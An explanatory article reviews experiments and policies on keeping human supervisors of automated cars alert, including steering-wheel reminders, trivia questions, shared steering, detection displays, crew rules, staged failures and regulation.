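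Holding the wheel seemed to help a great deal in an experiment at Delft. Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, had students supervise a simulated car while doing a number-memory task on a laptop. After about a minute, the car drove at a fallen tree without warning. Ten of the 13 people told to keep their hands off the wheel did nothing, compared with 2 of the 13 told to keep a hand on it. If holding the wheel made no difference, a gap that large would occur in only about one in 200 such experiments.

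Keeping a hand on the wheel did not make people look at the road more. The eye tracker classified them as visually distracted 74% of the time with a hand on the wheel and 76% without. The researchers suggest that touching the wheel reminds people that steering is their job. It may also have shown participants that they could steer, since the researchers acknowledge that some might not have been sure what responses the simulator allowed. By the second obstacle, a stalled motorcycle a minute later, only two people in each group failed to respond.

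Volvo's third test-track experiment was less encouraging: 9 of the 30 drivers who got hands-on-wheel reminders hit the object, compared with 7 of the 30 who got none. Volvo's drivers had spent half an hour in a car that made no mistakes, whereas the Delft students had spent one minute. A hand on the wheel probably helps a distracted driver act once they realise something is wrong, but it does much less for a driver who is watching the obstacle and expects the car to brake.

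Koopman wants monitoring to become "attention management", in which the car helps the supervisor stay attentive and refuses to operate if they don't. He notes that a normal drive can turn into a fatal crash within seconds, while a person whose mind has drifted may need tens of seconds to understand the traffic again, so an alert alone is not enough. He argues that the car should also drive more cautiously as soon as it detects inattention, and make a stop that suits the surroundings if the supervisor still does not respond. This would allow more time even when the alert fails to restore attention, but it depends on the monitor detecting the lapse, which Ford's did not.

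### Eight easy questions

To test whether an extra task helps supervisors, Mishler and Chen played recorded questions eight times, at irregular intervals, during their 45-minute video drive. One group answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether January is the first month of the year. Another answered questions about the scene, such as whether the speed limit was 55 miles per hour. Everyone also had to press a key whenever an oncoming car crossed the centre line, which 68 of 1,350 cars did.

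People who were asked eight simple general-knowledge questions caught 98.0% of the dangerous cars, while those asked driving questions and those asked none both caught 94.5%. This is a large difference, equivalent to missing about 1.4 dangerous cars per person instead of 3.7. Response times rose from about 1.03 to 1.11 seconds over the drive, with no reliable difference between the groups.

The driving questions made people search the roadside for a sign when they were supposed to be watching oncoming cars. Mishler and Chen think this extra visual work cancelled the benefit of being more engaged. Their explanation allows for both overload and underload, and it implies that an added task should be short and rare and should leave the driver's eyes free.

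Other experiments mostly fit the rule. Mishler and Chen cite older simulator studies in which truck drivers did better with a brief spoken task every 15 minutes, and in which trivia questions helped people on monotonous drives. They also cite laboratory studies in which a continuous memory task made the vigilance decrement worse, and an analysis of many studies that found phone use while driving impaired hazard detection. The Delft students did badly with a laptop task that took their eyes off the road.

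Mishler and Chen's experiment does not show that supervisors can safely chat on the phone. Its questions never coincided with a dangerous car, so it could not measure what happens when a hazard appears in the middle of an answer. The participants were mostly young students who watched a monitor and pressed a space bar. It is also unknown whether the questions would still help in the fourth week, when owners might answer them as automatically as the Tesla drivers nudged the wheel. But a car could ask such questions at almost no cost, so a longer trial on real roads would be worthwhile.

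### Steering together

With shared steering, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, so the driver can feel what the car is about to do and correct it without switching the automation off.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared this with "traded" control, in which the automation disengages when the driver applies more than a small force and re-engages when the driver relaxes. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets steered along a rural road at 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic. Each did four drives of under two minutes in each mode. At some point in every drive, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist.

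Drivers reacted sooner with shared steering than with traded control, by 1.33 standard deviations, a very large difference. Part of it may come from how reactions were timed. With shared steering, a reaction counted when the driver's force opposed the automation's, while with traded control it counted when authority passed to the driver. Time to collision, which measures how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist, is more comparable. Shared steering did better on this too, but only by about 0.35 standard deviations.

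The conditions were also ideal for staying alert, because the researchers had warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it created a risk of one about every two minutes. The result suggests that shared steering helps people who expect trouble to correct it a little earlier. It does not show whether shared steering would keep them expecting trouble after a month without any. George's team present their findings only as preliminary evidence for their method.

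Some earlier work is consistent with this. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it 15.2% of the time with shared steering and 21.2% when steering alone. The experiment compared shared steering with ordinary driving rather than with supervising automation.

When the driver and the car share the steering, the car can steer against the driver even when the driver is right. Some of George's participants said that forces against their intention made them feel they were losing control. Drivers who felt more in control also tended to have reacted later, so asking people whether they feel in control is a poor test of a design. Weak forces avoid the conflict but give less guidance. Sharing the steering also rules out hands-free driving, which some manufacturers sell.

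### Showing what the car has missed

A display could reveal a silent failure before the car acts on it. If the screen outlines every pedestrian the software has detected, the driver can tell from a missing outline that the software has not detected someone.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) exposed 48 drivers in a simulator to six silent failures each. A quarter of the drivers saw outlines around detected objects, projected onto the view ahead, a quarter saw the car's planned path, a quarter saw both, and a quarter saw neither. During a failure, the outline was missing or the path ran through the hazard.

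Drivers took over in time in about 85% of the failures, and the displays did not significantly change that rate. There were only about 55 failures per display, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point improvement. The researchers emphasise an indirect effect. Drivers with displays reported better awareness of the situation, and drivers who reported better awareness took over successfully more often.

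That chain is weaker than it sounds, because participants filled in the awareness questionnaire after each event, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence their answers. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian is probably more likely to say they knew what was going on than someone who has just hit one.

The displays had a clearer and more worrying effect on trust. Drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust about 16 points higher than those with no display, and those who saw both the path and the outlines rated it about 21 points higher (answers ranged from 0 to 91), even though the car had failed just as often. Drivers already tend to become complacent with a reliable car, so a display that raises trust without clearly improving takeovers could make complacency worse. The outlines alone did not raise trust significantly and produced the highest awareness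 ratings, which makes them the more promising design. However, the driver still has to notice when an outline is missing, which is hard when nearly every pedestrian has one.

### Crews, breaks and cameras

Companies can control safety drivers far more closely than manufacturers can control owners, but there is less published evidence on whether this works. The best-known measure is putting a second person in the car. In a hypothetical example, a driver alone misses 10% of failures. If a second person also misses 10% and their lapses are independent, only 1% of failures get past both. But if each relaxes because the other is watching and so misses 30%, 9% get past both, and the company pays a second salary for almost no improvement over one driver. Their lapses are also unlikely to be independent, since a failure that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other.

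The second person normally has no controls, so they have to warn the driver, who then has to understand and react. At 40 mph the car travels about 59 feet for every second this takes. The stronger argument for a crew of two is that a colleague's presence puts social pressure on the driver to stay attentive, which was missing in Tempe. A colleague can also tell when the driver is getting sleepy. No experiment seems to have compared the miss rates of one-person and two-person crews. Uber's decision to drop the second person was not a fair test, because the company also changed other things and reviewed little of its video.

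Shift limits deal mainly with sleepiness. They can't prevent the decline in vigilance seen in Greenlee's simulator study, which came almost entirely between the first ten minutes and the next ten. To avoid that decline, a crew would have to swap places every 15 or 20 minutes, assuming that time in the other seat restores attention. A lone driver who stopped for five minutes after every 20 minutes of driving would lose a fifth of the working day.

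Waymo published a fatigue framework for its test drivers in 2022. It combines prevention, monitoring and mitigation so that the company does not rely on drivers to recognise their own fatigue. This is sensible because participants in Greenlee's harder conditions did not rate the work as harder. But the framework is a management plan rather than an experiment, and a rested driver can still be complacent.

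Cabin video can catch deliberate violations even if staff review only a sample. If a company checks a random 5% of shifts, a driver who watches television on every shift has about an even chance of being caught within 14 shifts and a 90% chance within 45. On the night of the Tempe crash, an automatic alert might have helped where later review would not, because the driver had already looked down for a long time on her first loop. The drawbacks are that drivers are under constant surveillance at work and that the company needs staff or software to deal with the alerts.

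### Failures inserted on purpose

Because real weapons are rare in airport baggage, screening software adds a false image of a weapon to the X-rays of some bags and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. This makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback and lets the employer measure each screener's miss rate. Test cars could similarly drift towards a lane marking or brake late from time to time, with the software ready to correct the error if the safety driver did not.

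The idea addresses the main weakness of the other measures: they check whether people are looking but not whether they are ready to intervene. It would also solve much of the measurement problem. A company that needs 300 failures to show that its drivers miss fewer than 1% could create one every 100 miles and finish in 30,000 miles, instead of driving 3 million miles to encounter enough real ones.

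But a false weapon cannot explode, whereas a car that drifts on purpose is really drifting. Let *f* be the rate of real failures, *g* the rate of inserted ones, *m* the miss rate once drivers know about the tests, and *q* the chance that the software fails to recover safely from an inserted failure that the driver missed. Dangerous events per mile are then

*R* = *f* × *m* + *g* × *m* × *q*

Suppose a car has 100 real failures per million miles and its drivers miss 20% of them, which leaves 20 uncorrected. The company then inserts a test failure every 100 miles, or 10,000 per million, and the miss rate drops to 5%. Drivers now miss only 5 real failures, but they also miss 500 inserted ones. If the software fails to recover from 1% of those 500, that adds 5 dangerous events, for a total of 10, half the original number. If it fails to recover from 5%, that adds 25, for a total of 30, and the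 tests have made the car more dangerous. The break-even point in this invented example is 3%.

A good company might do much better than 3%, since its software makes the error deliberately and can wait for an empty road. But real failures do the least harm on empty roads, and drivers might learn to expect tests only there. They might also learn to recognise the staged errors, or raise more false alarms, as people did in visual search after bursts of frequent targets. A false alarm in a car can mean hard braking in traffic. Other road users, who haven't agreed to the tests, would bear part of the risk.

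No developer appears to have said publicly that it inserts failures on public roads. Using a closed track would remove the risk to the public, but drivers would know when to be suspicious. A safer version for the road would falsify only the display, without changing how the car drives. For example, it could hide the outline around a parked car and ask the driver to report the missing outline. This would test whether drivers check what the software has detected, which is only part of their job, and the company would have to make sure they did not spend the shift staring at the screen.

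### What regulators and raters require

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, sets rules for systems that assist with both steering and speed. As adopted, it requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and to escalate its warnings if the driver does not respond. European Union countries are among those that apply it, but the United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations.

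Two consumer rating programmes also put pressure on carmakers, though without legal force. Euro NCAP, in Europe, weighs how much assistance a system gives against how well it keeps the driver engaged, so a very capable system with weak monitoring loses marks. IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial automation in March 2024. It looks for monitoring of both hands and eyes, alerts that reach more than one sense, and a car that slows down when the driver ignores them. In the first round, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor and only one acceptable.

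American federal regulators have mostly acted after systems are already on the road. NHTSA collects crash reports and can seek a recall, as it did with Autopilot, but it has largely left the design of driver monitoring to manufacturers. In 2024, Mueller and colleagues noted that the agency's guidance on driver-assistance interfaces was almost a decade out of date, although NHTSA was collecting data on how safeguards work in practice.

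All of these schemes assess equipment, such as cameras, because inspectors can check it quickly. None requires a manufacturer to show how many of the car's failures drivers miss. The IIHS results suggest that such a requirement matters, because drivers can comply better with a reminder system each week while watching the road less.

### Doing without the supervisor

One alternative is to reverse the roles, so that the human drives and the automation intervenes only when needed. Cabrall and colleagues tried this in the same experiment. When the eye tracker classified the driver as distracted, the automation steered back to the middle of the lane and slowed down. In a second version, it did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something the automation could detect. The automation controlled the car 17% of the time in the second version, compared with 56% in the first,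 and drivers preferred the second.

People who had to drive looked away 54% of the time, compared with 75% for those who supervised. But they hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters. A group who drove without automation while doing the same memory task had no collisions in 24 encounters.

The researchers attributed most of the collisions to the simulation. In 18 cases, the software malfunctioned, either leaving a distracted driver in control or keeping control from an attentive one. In another 19, the driver was trying to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the automation. The second group is harder to dismiss, because reversing the roles was supposed to remove the difficulty of regaining control in time. The automation was also designed not to detect the obstacles, so it could not help a driver who was looking away. Reversing the roles deserves a better test than drives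 of under three minutes with faulty software, but ordinary driving has the better record so far.

The other option is to remove the human. A supervisor is useful only if they prevent more crashes than they cause. They prevent *f* × (1 − *m*) failures per mile, where *f* is the car's failure rate and *m* is the share of failures they miss. As the car improves, this number falls towards zero even if they stay attentive. The harm from mistaken takeovers, like the one that injured a motorcyclist in Mountain View, may not fall with it. So once the failure rate is low enough, the car is safer without a supervisor. Musk argued this in 2019, but he was wrong about when it would happen.

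There is evidence that some companies have reached that point in some places. George and colleagues note that early deployments of fully automated vehicles have had fewer crashes of certain types. Fatal crashes are too rare to confirm this quickly. If ordinary drivers have one fatal crash per 80 million miles, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 240 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is no higher.

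The test records are a reason for caution about removing supervisors. Waymo's safety drivers reported 52 disengagements per million miles in 2025. In Google's first simulations, one in five disengagements would have ended in a collision. If the same share applied to Waymo's test cars, removing their drivers would have caused about ten collisions per million miles, more than twice the rate of minor collisions that Tesla estimates for the average American. Companies use test drivers partly to try out new software and unfamiliar streets, so this figure does not describe Waymo's driverless service. But it suggests that a company can be ready to remove the supervisor from one fleet while still needing one in another.

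Supervision can continue even when the person is no longer in the car. Koopman describes how a remote supervisor might watch ten vehicles at once. That person would see failures ten times as often as someone in a single car, which might help with vigilance. But they would first have to notice which car was failing and then act through a video link.
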